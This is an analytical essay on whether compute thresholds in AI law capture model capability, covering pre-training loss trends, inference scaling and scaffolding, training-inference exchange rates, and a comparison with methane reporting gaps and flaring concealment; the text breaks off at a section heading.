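Most of the improvement in pre-training loss since GPT-4 is recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed 13 models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years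 later. On this reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning, with GPT-4.5, a much larger model, as the exception. Pre-training improved rapidly from GPT-5.3 onwards.

Anthropic replied with its own losses on 4 December. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pre-training loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. The figures below are from 机器之心's detailed Chinese account, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

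| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The first three models had nearly identical losses, which supports Epoch AI's guess that o1 was built on GPT-4o. Yet their scores rose by 22 points, more than a year's progress if the industry's recent pace on the public index is a fair guide. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Longer thinking presumably accounts for some of the rest.

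The same three models also give some support to Ord. When OpenAI launched o3, it indicated that the model had used about ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1. The score rose by 15.5 points from GPT-4o to o1 but by only 6.5 from o1 to o3, although the second step took far more computation. Three models can't establish a trend, especially when they also differ in other ways.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 27 points higher than o3 and also had a much lower loss. It had more reinforcement learning as well, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from pre-training and how much from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models followed a similar pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. By November 2026 the loss had fallen to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 179.4. The two companies measure loss on different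 text, so their losses can't be compared.

Some of the apparent jump at OpenAI could come from the measurement. Ord points out that the test uses code, and recent models train more heavily on code. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o, and it acknowledges that the test set is small. But Anthropic's separate data also seem to fall faster in 2026, though less sharply than OpenAI's, so measurement problems are unlikely to explain the whole jump.

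The timing may also have an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, fixed the problem in early 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the rapid fall is partly OpenAI catching up and may not continue. It would still mean that better pre-training was available all along and that OpenAI gained a lot from getting it to work.

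According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR found no matching speed-up in either of two capability indices. Its researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, a skill that can improve while loss barely changes. OpenAI may have relied more on that skill before 2026 and more on pre-training afterwards, which would make the overall pace look steady.

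nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, another running series on LessWrong, has a related suggestion from late 2026. OpenAI's progress on the public capabilities index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Both changes could be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, which may simply have reached Anthropic later. Others attribute Anthropic's change to AI agents helping with research, and the index alone can't settle the matter.

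The best attempt to measure how much capability comes from each stage of training uses models whose parameters anyone can download. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the base-model loss of 19 such reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, then fitted a formula that predicts the capability score from the loss and the release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of that pace remained when loss was held constant, with a 95% range from 35% to 75%.

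Ivanov got about the same result when measuring loss on code, web pages or a mixture of other text, which weakens the objection to OpenAI's use of code, at least for these models. The 52% includes the effects of longer thinking and any ability gained by training on a stronger model's answers, as well as reinforcement learning. Ivanov thinks the figure may not apply to the leading companies' closed models. Still, half is a more credible rough estimate than "nearly all" or "very little".

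### Equal totals, unequal models

How much an operation adds in one stage of training depends on the other stages, so even a perfect division of past progress wouldn't give a fixed value for an operation in each. Raschka describes pre-training as supplying the knowledge and post-training as making it accessible. A base model that fails all 16 attempts at a problem gains nothing from reinforcement learning, while a slightly better one that succeeds once may gain a lot. The same 10²⁴ operations of reinforcement learning could therefore add almost nothing to one model's capability and a great deal to another's.

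Adding up all the training compute hides this, even if the developer leaves nothing out. GPT-4.5 was larger than o3's base model and very probably took more computation in total, although OpenAI has published neither figure. It also had the lower loss. Yet o3 scored 12 points higher, so ranking the two models by either training compute or loss probably puts them in the wrong order. Kaplan, quoted by Faisal, concludes that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

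Adding up training operations treats each one as contributing the same amount of capability, like a methane inventory that applies one emission factor to every source. Separate factors for each type of training would help if they stayed reasonably constant, as the leak rate for one type of valve might, but the capability gained per operation of reinforcement learning changes with its scale and with the base model. A factor for distillation would be even harder to set because it would also depend on the teacher model.

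Each pre-training operation also adds more capability than it used to. According to 机器之心, Kaplan says better algorithms have driven so much of the recent progress that total training compute is now a much worse indicator of a model's ability than loss. Developers still need enormous amounts of computation for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. But Kaplan thinks a company could remain at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the California and New York definitions.

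## What inference compute and scaffolding add

Training compute totals leave out inference compute and scaffolding. They remain a fair guide to which models need scrutiny if those two add little to a finished model. But if inference compute and scaffolding improve a model as much as ten or a hundred times the training compute would have, a model well below a threshold could do things lawmakers expected only from models above it.

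### How extra computation improves an answer

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let the model reason for longer. A model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token it writes, so it has very few steps to work with if it must answer at once. If it writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning first, it gets 5,000 steps, and each can use what the earlier ones produced. Reinforcement learning teaches models to use these extra steps well, for instance by checking a step and going back.

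Developers can also have the model make many attempts and then select one. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 40% for ten attempts and 99.4% for a hundred. The developer still needs a way to identify the right answer. A common fallback is to take the most frequent one, but if the model gives the right answer 5% of the time and the same wrong answer 30% of the time, a vote among a hundred answers will almost always pick the wrong one.

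Search instead uses the computation to score unfinished attempts and continue only the promising ones. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which ran its neural network thousands of times before each move to look ahead. The trained network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without this search, about the level of a professional player, and 5,185 with it. A lead of 400 Elo points means winning ten games for each one lost, so 2,130 points is a very large gain for an unchanged network. Go suits search unusually well because its rules determine exactly which moves are legal and who has won.

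Scaffolding is software that gives a model tools. Most AI agents run in a loop in which the model chooses an action, such as running a program, the software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again. Long tasks produce more text than a model can take in at once, so the software regularly replaces older text with a summary, a step developers call compaction.

A scaffold can also organise copies of a model into a team. In METR's Triframe, one copy suggests a strategy before every action, several more propose actions, and others rate the proposals, and the software carries out only the best. When METR (2026) compared scaffolds in February, the choice made little difference. GPT-5 did no better in Codex, OpenAI's own coding scaffold, than in Triframe. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well in a basic loop and in Anthropic's Claude Code, which can start helper agents. The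 test compared only competent scaffolds, however, and a model with no loop couldn't have run any programs.

Specialised scaffolds can also lose their lead as token budgets grow. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) compared scaffolds using the model Kimi K2.7 on a packing puzzle. One that keeps a population of candidate programs and repeatedly alters them led an ordinary agent by more than 300 Elo points at about 100,000 tokens, but the ordinary agent had caught up by roughly a million. Scaffolds can also lower costs. R&D World reports that GPT-6 Astra's standard run on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, cost $26,098, while a run with OpenAI's software for managing the model's context cost $18,817.

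### Tasks whose answers a computer can check

Extra computation helps most when the model or its user can find out whether an answer is right. The best evidence comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The researchers gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks and let them submit up to 999 answers to each task. In one condition, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, while in the other it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved.

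On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, repeated submissions added 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, where the models could run code, feedback made no statistically significant difference, perhaps because the models could already check much of their own work.

Even the smaller figure is generous, because McFadyen and colleagues credited a model if any of its submissions was right, even when the model had no way to identify the right one. A user would probably get the first or last submission. Scoring only those lowered the results on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, a medical test on which models often reached a good answer and then changed it. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, models that reached a correct answer kept it.

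Spending more on inference can help with some tasks in a field but not others. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) used completed runs on two cybersecurity benchmarks to calculate what each model would have scored on a smaller budget. Success rose with the budget on Cybench, an offensive benchmark, but more expensive runs on a defensive benchmark didn't necessarily do better, because the extra money often went on more searches after the agent had already missed the key piece of evidence.

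Tasks that need judgment may gain least from inference compute and scaffolding, although there is less evidence for this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI tests for METR, whose staff considered none of them useful. This is better evidence of what models can do now than of what a larger compute budget would add. But a developer who generated a hundred draft tests would gain little without an easy way to find the good one.

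### The same model with a larger budget

McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at the budgets typical of published evaluations with scores at much larger budgets. The last column below puts each result on a common scale, on the rough assumption that every tenfold increase in budget brings the same gain.

| Benchmark | Typical budget → larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
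|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Extra tokens hardly helped on TerminalBench, but the budget rose by only 37%, and all six models were still improving when their tokens ran out. HealthBench is the exception to the pattern that more tokens help, since 625 times the budget made almost no difference. The 11.7-point gain on FrontierMath is the least certain figure because the sample had only 12 problems, so the gain is between one and two more problems solved.

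AISI found larger gains on hacking tasks. It measured a task's length by how long a skilled person would need, and a model's time horizon here is the length of task it completes 80% of the time. *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. One simulated attack on a company network would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

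These budgets are cheap. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Most of the tokens in a long session are the agent's own history, which the software feeds back in at every step. Chips can reuse much of their earlier work on that history. In one set of sessions that Liu and colleagues ran, the chips had to process only about 3 million of 100 million tokens afresh.

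On software tasks, by contrast, METR found that raising Claude Opus 4.5's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the model's time horizon. The two findings can be reconciled, because METR started from a budget more than three times as large as AISI's lower one and tested a model from November 2025, while AISI's best models were newer. AISI also says that its finding may not hold for all software engineering.

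Part of AISI's gain also comes from giving the agent enough tokens to finish the task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates using more compute on a given task from taking on a larger task. AISI finds that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in line with the time a person would need, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one and billions for a week's work. A limit of 2.5 million tokens therefore stops an agent partway through a 14-hour task, however capable it is. In that case, a larger budget lets the agent show an ability it already gained in training rather than making up for missing training.

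### Why the gains level off

A made-up test of 400 problems shows how repeated attempts can keep raising a model's score for a long time and then stop. On each attempt at a problem, the model has a 1 in 10 chance of success for 100 of the problems, 1 in 100 for another 100, 1 in 1,000 for another 100, and no chance for the last 100. A computer recognises any correct answer.

| Attempts per problem | Problems solved |
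|---|---|
| 10 | 76 |
| 100 | 173 |
| 1,000 | 263 |
| 10,000 | 300 |
| 100,000 | 300 |

For a while, each tenfold increase in attempts adds a similar number of solved problems. AISI found this pattern on its hacking tasks, where each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. In this example, the total stops rising at 300 because more attempts don't help with problems the model can't solve. Somebody who stopped at 1,000 attempts could easily extend the earlier trend and expect 350 solved problems at 10,000.

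Agents that revise their work can learn from what went wrong, so they should do better than independent sampling, which means starting afresh each time and keeping the best result. Liu and colleagues tested whether they do, using four agents on 14 tasks that award a continuous score, such as making a program run faster. With independent sampling, each of 11 attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the best of ten beats a single attempt ten times out of 11. Making ten times as many attempts therefore wins at odds of ten to one, which is an advantage of 400 Elo points.

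Several agents at first improved faster than independent sampling would have, but by 100 million tokens all four were still improving only at a slower rate than that. Liu and colleagues suspect that an agent commits early to one approach and then refines it. METR saw something similar when Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, found only at the last step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway.

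Dividing the token budget among separate sessions recovers some of the loss. On the packing puzzle, Kimi K2.7's gains fell below the sampling rate after about 38 million tokens. Three sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat one long session by 264 Elo points, producing the better solution about 82% of the time, and beat ten short sessions by 355 points. The formula for choosing the number of sessions rounds down and would have given two, but three did best of the six divisions tested. A plateau in one long run may therefore reflect how the software used the tokens as much as what the model can do.

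Unlike AI agents, leading contestants in programming contests lasting 10 to 14 days gained more with each doubling of time. Liu and colleagues chose people from the top 50, which favours those who improved late, so the results for ordinary programmers might be less impressive. Ord sees the same contrast in METR's cost data, where each agent's time horizon levels off as spending rises while that of humans keeps increasing. METR (2026) has proposed measuring agents by the budget at which people become better value.

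### Testing the exchange rate

In 2023, before reasoning models existed, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated how far developers could trade training compute for inference compute. Their rule of thumb was that a technique could cut training compute about tenfold in exchange for 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. By that rule, using ten times the inference compute could substitute for about a 3- to 10-fold increase in training compute.

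Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes researchers who warn that techniques and domains vary too much for precise figures. One technique they considered, training a smaller model on more data so that it needs less compute to run, can't be applied to a finished model.

Ord used the exchange rate to show how a threshold might fail. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10,000 times as much inference compute and performs like one trained with 10²⁷. Since 10,000 is four tenfold steps, the equivalent training compute is:

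Equivalent training compute = 10²⁴ × r⁴

Here r is the value of ten times the inference, expressed as a multiple of training compute.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimates a newer rate from public test results. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla puts the trade at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times the inference for a tenth of the training. But the two token counts are only about 14 times apart, which would make inference a better substitute for training than the stated rate implies.

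| Rate | r | Equivalent training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the 2023 range, rounded | 3 | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| Low end before rounding | 3.16 | 10²⁶ |
| Ruiloba Portilla, as stated | 5.2 | 7 × 10²⁶ |
| Ord's example | 5.6 | 10²⁷ |
| Ruiloba Portilla, from the token counts | 7.3 | 3 × 10²⁷ |
| High end of the 2023 range | 10 | 10²⁸ |

Small differences in r compound over four steps. At the bottom of the range, rounding 3.16 to 3 changes whether the model reaches the 10²⁶ threshold in California and New York. The newer rate doesn't settle the question, because it comes from comparing different models at one score on one test. It is also based on tokens instead of FLOP, and a smaller model usually needs fewer operations per token.

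Ruiloba Portilla nevertheless thinks the data weaken Ord's example, because the gains from extra inference plateau. Without a plateau, even the stated rate would take the model past 10²⁶ in four steps. Epoch AI says the trade usually works only over a limited span, often a few orders of magnitude. If extra inference stopped helping after a factor of 100, even the most generous rate would bring the model only to 10²⁶. If it stopped helping after a factor of 1,000, the result would be between 3 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁷, depending on the rate.

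Ord acknowledges the plateaus but expects companies to push them back. He notes that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model. This shows that using that much compute is possible, but not that one model can benefit across the whole range, since o3 was also trained differently.

Less extreme cases are more plausible. The same 10²⁴ model would need only 10 to 125 times the inference to match one at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. With ten times the inference, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under the American thresholds, could match one trained with about 3 × 10²⁶ to 9 × 10²⁶. Many capable models are now under those thresholds, including most of the Claude models released in 2026, which were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

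The exchange rate also overstates how far inference can replace training. It compares a small model using a lot of inference with a large one using little, but the owner of the large model can use more inference too. In an AISI study of simulated cyberattacks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%. With the budget fixed at 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed in a 32-step attack rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

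Newer models also tend to gain more from a large inference budget. METR (2026) thinks newer models reach some scores that earlier models could hardly have reached with any budget, and McFadyen and colleagues found that later models solved harder tasks and were more reliable on the old ones. Training compute could therefore still rank models roughly correctly by ability, but a fixed threshold does not account for the rising level of ability associated with a given number of FLOP.

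### A few expensive answers or a service for everyone

Suppose an ordinary answer costs 10 cents and an answer with 10,000 times the inference costs $1,000. A criminal group that needs 50 such answers would pay $50,000. A company that gave one a day to each of a million users would spend $1 billion a day. The group may be able to afford these answers long before the company can afford to offer them to all its users.

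Chips impose the same limit. Ord notes that if each copy of a model needs 100 times as much inference compute, the same data centres can run only a hundredth as many copies. That would slow a new model's effect on the economy, but it offers little protection against someone who needs help with one dangerous task. Ord suggests that people might use as much as 100,000 times the inference compute for a handful of important problems.

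Some tests already use large amounts of inference compute. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, agents rebuild whole programs without seeing the source code. They can run the original program and compare outputs, so they can check their work exactly, and each attempt may use up to 10 billion tokens. According to The Decoder, one run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, whereas other coding benchmarks often stop at $1 to $10 per task. That is expensive for one test result but not for a large program, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the hardest programs in the benchmark would take a human engineer weeks to months.

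Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At that pace, a $1,000 answer would cost $100 to $200 after one year and $10 to $40 after two. Some of the fall is due to newer models, so the cheaper answer may come from a different model. Meanwhile, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity overall.

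Even answers that take a lot of computation use little compared with training. Suppose a model uses 500 billion parameters for each token, and a session runs to 100 million tokens, of which the chips process 3 million afresh. At two operations per parameter, that is 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, leaving aside the extra work of handling a long history. It would take more than 30 million such sessions to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Adding one user's inference to a model's training total would therefore barely change it, even if the session achieved something the model had never done before.

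### When inference becomes training

Ord distinguishes inference at deployment, which responds to a request, from inference during training, which produces material for improving a model. Training-compute counts leave out deployment inference but often include inference during training.

A developer can build the gains from extra inference compute into a new model by training it on the correct answers from many attempts. If the old model solved a certain kind of problem once in 20 tries and the new one succeeds on most first attempts, every user can get a correct answer without the compute for dozens of tries. The developer can then repeat the process with the new model, which Ord calls iterated distillation and amplification.

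AlphaGo Zero used search to find better moves than its network would have chosen alone, trained the network to predict those moves, and searched again with the improved network. Ord estimates that it repeated this cycle about 1,160 times in 40 days. In 2025 he thought it unclear whether the method would work as well for language models, because each cycle might bring a smaller improvement or need a larger model. Ruiloba Portilla argues that cheaper inference has since made the necessary data much more affordable, but finds no direct evidence of whether companies are running the full cycle.

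If they are, the EU's count will include more of the computation behind new abilities than if they left it all to deployment. Some will still happen during deployment, however. Even after those 1,160 rounds, AlphaGo Zero's network gained 2,130 Elo points from searching during play.

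## Whether the activity moved to avoid the count

Oil companies release more methane than official inventories list, and AI developers get a growing share of capability from computation that the thresholds leave out. Neither fact shows that anyone moved anything to escape a count. Three questions help to tell displacement from omission:

1. Did the activity move after the rule appeared, or after people could see it coming?
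2. Would it have moved without the rule?
3. Did the people who moved it gain because nobody counted it in its new place?

Any one of these alone can easily mislead. Suppose a city starts charging lorries to cross a bridge, and crossings fall by a fifth the next month. The timing suggests the charge was the cause, and every haulier that stayed away saved money. But if a factory on the far side closed that week, most of those lorries would have stopped crossing anyway. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the charge, so the best evidence usually comes from internal documents or from comparisons with similar places that have no such rule.

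### Most of the methane gap is older than the measurements

The timing suggests that most of the methane missing from inventories did not result from operators trying to avoid the count. The EPA's low leak factors come from fieldwork in the early 1990s, and tank hatches stood open long before aircraft could detect them. Operators also gain little from an unnoticed leak beyond saving the cost of a repair, because they can't sell gas that has escaped.

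Emissions estimates can rise even when operators change nothing. Schmeisser and Gordon (2026), in *The More We Look, the More We Find*, expect that Tanager-2, a newly launched Carbon Mapper satellite, might raise estimates simply by improving detection. But part of the gap could be a response to counting. Alvarez and colleagues suspected that workers tidy up when they know a measurement team is coming, which would lower emissions for that day but not for the rest of the year.

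### Enclosed burners

The best-known suspected case of concealment is the enclosed burner, a tall cylinder with the flame inside at the bottom. Colorado adopted a ban on routine flaring in 2020, and it took effect in 2021. According to Gas Outlook's *Colorado natural gas flaring occurs out of public view* (2024), Andrew Klooster of the campaign group Earthworks could not remember seeing a traditional open flare at a Colorado production site in the previous couple of years. Companies are still allowed to burn gas there for safety, during drilling or with special permission, but they now do it out of sight. Tall open flames remain common in the Permian Basin.

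The timing doesn't show why operators switched to enclosed flares. When Colorado adopted the ban in November 2020, a resident of one oil-producing county told The Colorado Sun (2020) that the flares near her had at first been like "tiki torches" but that the operator had since enclosed them. The operator may have been preparing for the ban, or it may have wanted a cleaner burn. Gas Outlook reports that some Colorado air permits require enclosed burners to destroy 95% of the gas that reaches them.

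Manufacturers and operators say that an enclosure shields the flame from the weather and allows a cleaner burn, destroying 95–98% of the gas. Earthworks says very few independent tests support those figures. Gas Outlook describes two Colorado burners that failed inspections, with efficiencies of 69.6% and 67%. At 69.6%, about 15 times as much methane escapes as at 98%. A campaign group chose these two failures, so they don't show how a typical burner performs. But the state requires a test only when a burner is new and every five years after that, so officials have little evidence either way.

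The industry was divided over the ban. JPT, a petroleum engineers' magazine, quoted the head of the Colorado Oil and Gas Association calling venting and flaring "incredibly rare" in the state and the new rules unnecessary, but some of the largest producers supported the rules.

Colorado's official figures come from operators' reports, and operators must report the gas they burn whether or not anyone can see the flame. Enclosing a flare therefore leaves the gas in the count but makes the count harder to check, because satellites track flaring by detecting heat.

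Those satellites would probably have had trouble detecting flares in Colorado anyway. The World Bank's *Updating the Global Gas Flaring Tracker and Data Methodology* (2026) puts the smallest flare they can reliably detect at about 8,000 cubic metres of gas a day. Gas Outlook reports that Colorado operators flared and vented 671 million cubic feet in 2023, down 74% from 2021. That is about 52,000 cubic metres a day for the whole state. If seven sites burned equal shares of it in steady, open flames, each would fall below the detection limit.

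Hiding flames from satellites is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the switch in Colorado, although some operators may well have welcomed the concealment. Governments elsewhere take possible concealment seriously. In the High Ambition Coalition's 2024 open letter, *The G20 Can Alter the Course of our Planet’s Destiny*, eleven ministers called for an end to enclosed burners "where they are used to hide emissions", wording that would still allow burners installed for other reasons.

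### Venting where there used to be a flame

An operator could also evade heat-detecting satellites by releasing the gas unburned, which is much worse for the climate. Fortune (2022) describes a BP site where a flare had gone out and methane was pouring from the pipe. But that was an equipment failure, and an unlit flare is displacement only if someone leaves it unlit to avoid detection.

The World Bank's new catalogue of flares, which combines detections from 2012 to 2025, makes such cases easier to find. If a flare burns steadily for years and then disappears for a few months, the catalogue marks it as possibly unlit. The operator may instead have shut the well or started capturing the gas, so someone still has to check for methane.

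Methane satellites can detect gas that is vented instead of flared, except where the flare would have been small. If the smallest flare that heat-sensing satellites can detect went out, and its gas were pure methane, about 230 kg an hour would escape. GHGSat and Tanager-1 can usually detect that much in good conditions if one of them is observing the site. An operator who vents gas to hide a flare from heat-sensing satellites therefore risks detection by methane satellites, and that risk is growing.

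### The same flame under another name

The strongest evidence of companies taking advantage of a definition concerns a voluntary pledge. Under a World Bank initiative, sixty companies have promised to end "routine" flaring by 2030. Flaring is routine when companies burn gas because they consider it too costly or difficult to capture, sell or put back underground, and companies decide for themselves which flares count as routine.

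The Examination's *Oil companies say they're ending routine gas flaring*, published with Bloomberg News in October 2026, found about 2,000 flares at oil fields and drilling sites that were burning in more than half of the clear satellite observations from 2024. Companies that had signed the pledge operated hundreds of them. Some flares still burned most of the time in fields where the operators said routine flaring had ended. Diamondback Energy, which uses the World Bank's definition but hasn't signed the pledge, installed a 20-metre flare beside a Texas neighbourhood in 2024 and soon afterwards announced it had eliminated routine flaring.

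A company can avoid the count without moving any gas by reclassifying a flare from the category it has promised to eliminate to one it hasn't. Companies gain a better reputation, and several large ones have cited the pledge when asking governments for more lenient rules. There is also some evidence of intent, which is rare in cases like this. The Examination obtained emails in which Occidental Petroleum staff focused on the initiative's loopholes before the company signed. Internal World Bank documents show officials telling Occidental and others that they could, in essence, keep flaring where stopping was financially unattractive.

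The emails show that one company knew what the definition allowed, but not that it reclassified a particular flare. A flame that burns most nights could still fall outside the definition. Occidental didn't answer detailed questions about the emails. Diamondback says in its sustainability report that it sometimes cuts oil production to avoid flaring. The World Bank's manager for the initiative said it aims to increase awareness and pressure, and that flaring has grown more slowly in countries that endorsed the pledge than in others.

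### Fields that belong to somebody else

Selling a field takes its emissions out of the seller's total. If a company runs one field that emits 30,000 tonnes of methane a year and another that emits 10,000, selling the larger field cuts its reported emissions by three-quarters, even though the same amount of gas still reaches the air. The sale shouldn't change a national inventory that covers both owners, so it mainly distorts comparisons between companies. The field's emissions become harder to track if the buyer publishes less than the seller did.

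Companies also sell ageing fields for ordinary reasons, such as when a smaller operator can run them at lower cost. A fall in the seller's total doesn't show what the field emitted before and after the sale, or whether the seller's emissions target influenced the decision, and one would need to know both to call the sale displacement.

A company can leave emissions out of its total without selling anything. According to Clean Air Task Force's *New CATF report shows that flaring emissions are more than double* (2024), the flaring emissions of ten large international oil companies more than double when the total includes fields they partly own but don't operate. Companies normally use joint ownership to share the cost of an expensive field, so this gap is mostly omission. It could become displacement if a company let its partner take over operating a dirty field but kept its own share of the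 profits.

### Thresholds first, reasoning models second

For AI, the order of events is at least consistent with activity having moved to avoid the count. The dates of the EU's steps below come from Erben and colleagues, and the date of o1 comes from Ord.

| Date | Thresholds | Models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden's order sets a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ | |
| December 2023 | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act | |
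| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force | |
| September 2024 | | OpenAI announces o1 |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes the order | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| July 2025 | The Commission publishes its guidelines on what to count | xAI launches Grok 4 |
| August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models begin | |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | |

OpenAI announced o1 six weeks after the AI Act entered into force. It must have begun the work earlier, but since December 2023 it could have known roughly what the Act would contain.

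Ord points out that three groups independently developed a method of using extra computation to improve a model's output, then training the model on that output. All three had published by 2017, the year DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero and six years before any government set a compute threshold for language models.

No US threshold of this kind applied between January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order, and January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. If the threshold had been pushing American companies towards reasoning models, that pressure should have eased during that year. Instead, developers rapidly expanded reinforcement learning. This is only rough evidence against the American rule being an important cause, because the EU's threshold remained.

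### Why developers would have changed anyway

Caputo and Ord both suspect that high-quality training text was running short. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, cites an estimate of about 300 trillion tokens of text in the world, while leading models were using around 15 trillion. If developers increased the data twentyfold and the number of parameters in proportion, training compute could grow 400-fold, which would take almost four years at a growth rate of five times a year. But companies were reportedly disappointed with their largest new models well before reaching that limit.

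Developers have taken legal risks to get better text. Ord notes that court documents show that Meta trained on a Russian repository of copyrighted books because it couldn't otherwise match GPT-4, and that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

Reasoning models also offered a better return on spending. Making a model ten times larger raises the cost of every answer, including the easy ones. Ord explains that a developer can instead use 1,000 times more inference compute on a hard mathematics problem than on a simple question. The developer can also pass the cost on to the customers who want the extra compute, and OpenAI was charging ten times as much for access to the versions that used the most.

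Mathematics and programming suited the new methods because a computer can check the results. Caputo thinks AI companies probably also wanted models that could automate the companies' own research, for which coding is the most useful skill. They would have wanted such models whatever the threshold, and even without one.

### What developers gained from being uncounted

Companies gained less legally by shifting compute to reinforcement learning than the criticism of thresholds suggests, because reinforcement learning counts toward the thresholds in the EU, California and New York. Caputo notes that GPT-4 and similar models already exceeded the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that turned such a model into a reasoning model would add to a total already above that threshold.

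Grok 4 is an even clearer example of a model that wasn't trained to stay below a threshold. Ord estimates that its post-training used about 10²⁶ FLOP, and xAI's chart showed roughly the same amount for pre-training. The total would be around 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 20 times the EU threshold.

DeepSeek's R1 was below the thresholds. If DeepSeek's chips achieved 40% of an H100's peak speed, its 2.66 million chip-hours of pre-training come to about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the EU figure. A developer avoiding the threshold could have trained for twice as long. If a rule did push DeepSeek to use less compute, it was more likely the US restrictions on chip exports, which began in 2022.

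A developer could gain from moving compute to inference for users, since no law counts it. Ord suggests that OpenAI's deep research, a product built on o3 that writes long reports, may well have outperformed a system pre-trained with 10²⁶ FLOP while remaining below that number itself. Most of the Claude models of 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which would be consistent with either avoidance of the American thresholds or the better algorithms that Kaplan credits. They may still have exceeded the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

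None of this evidence shows a developer choosing a method to stay under a threshold. It shows that developers could benefit from the gap and that they had strong commercial reasons to choose the same methods anyway. Evidence like the Occidental emails, such as messages in which a developer's staff discuss how to keep a model under 10²⁵, would change that assessment.

### When a known gap becomes an incentive

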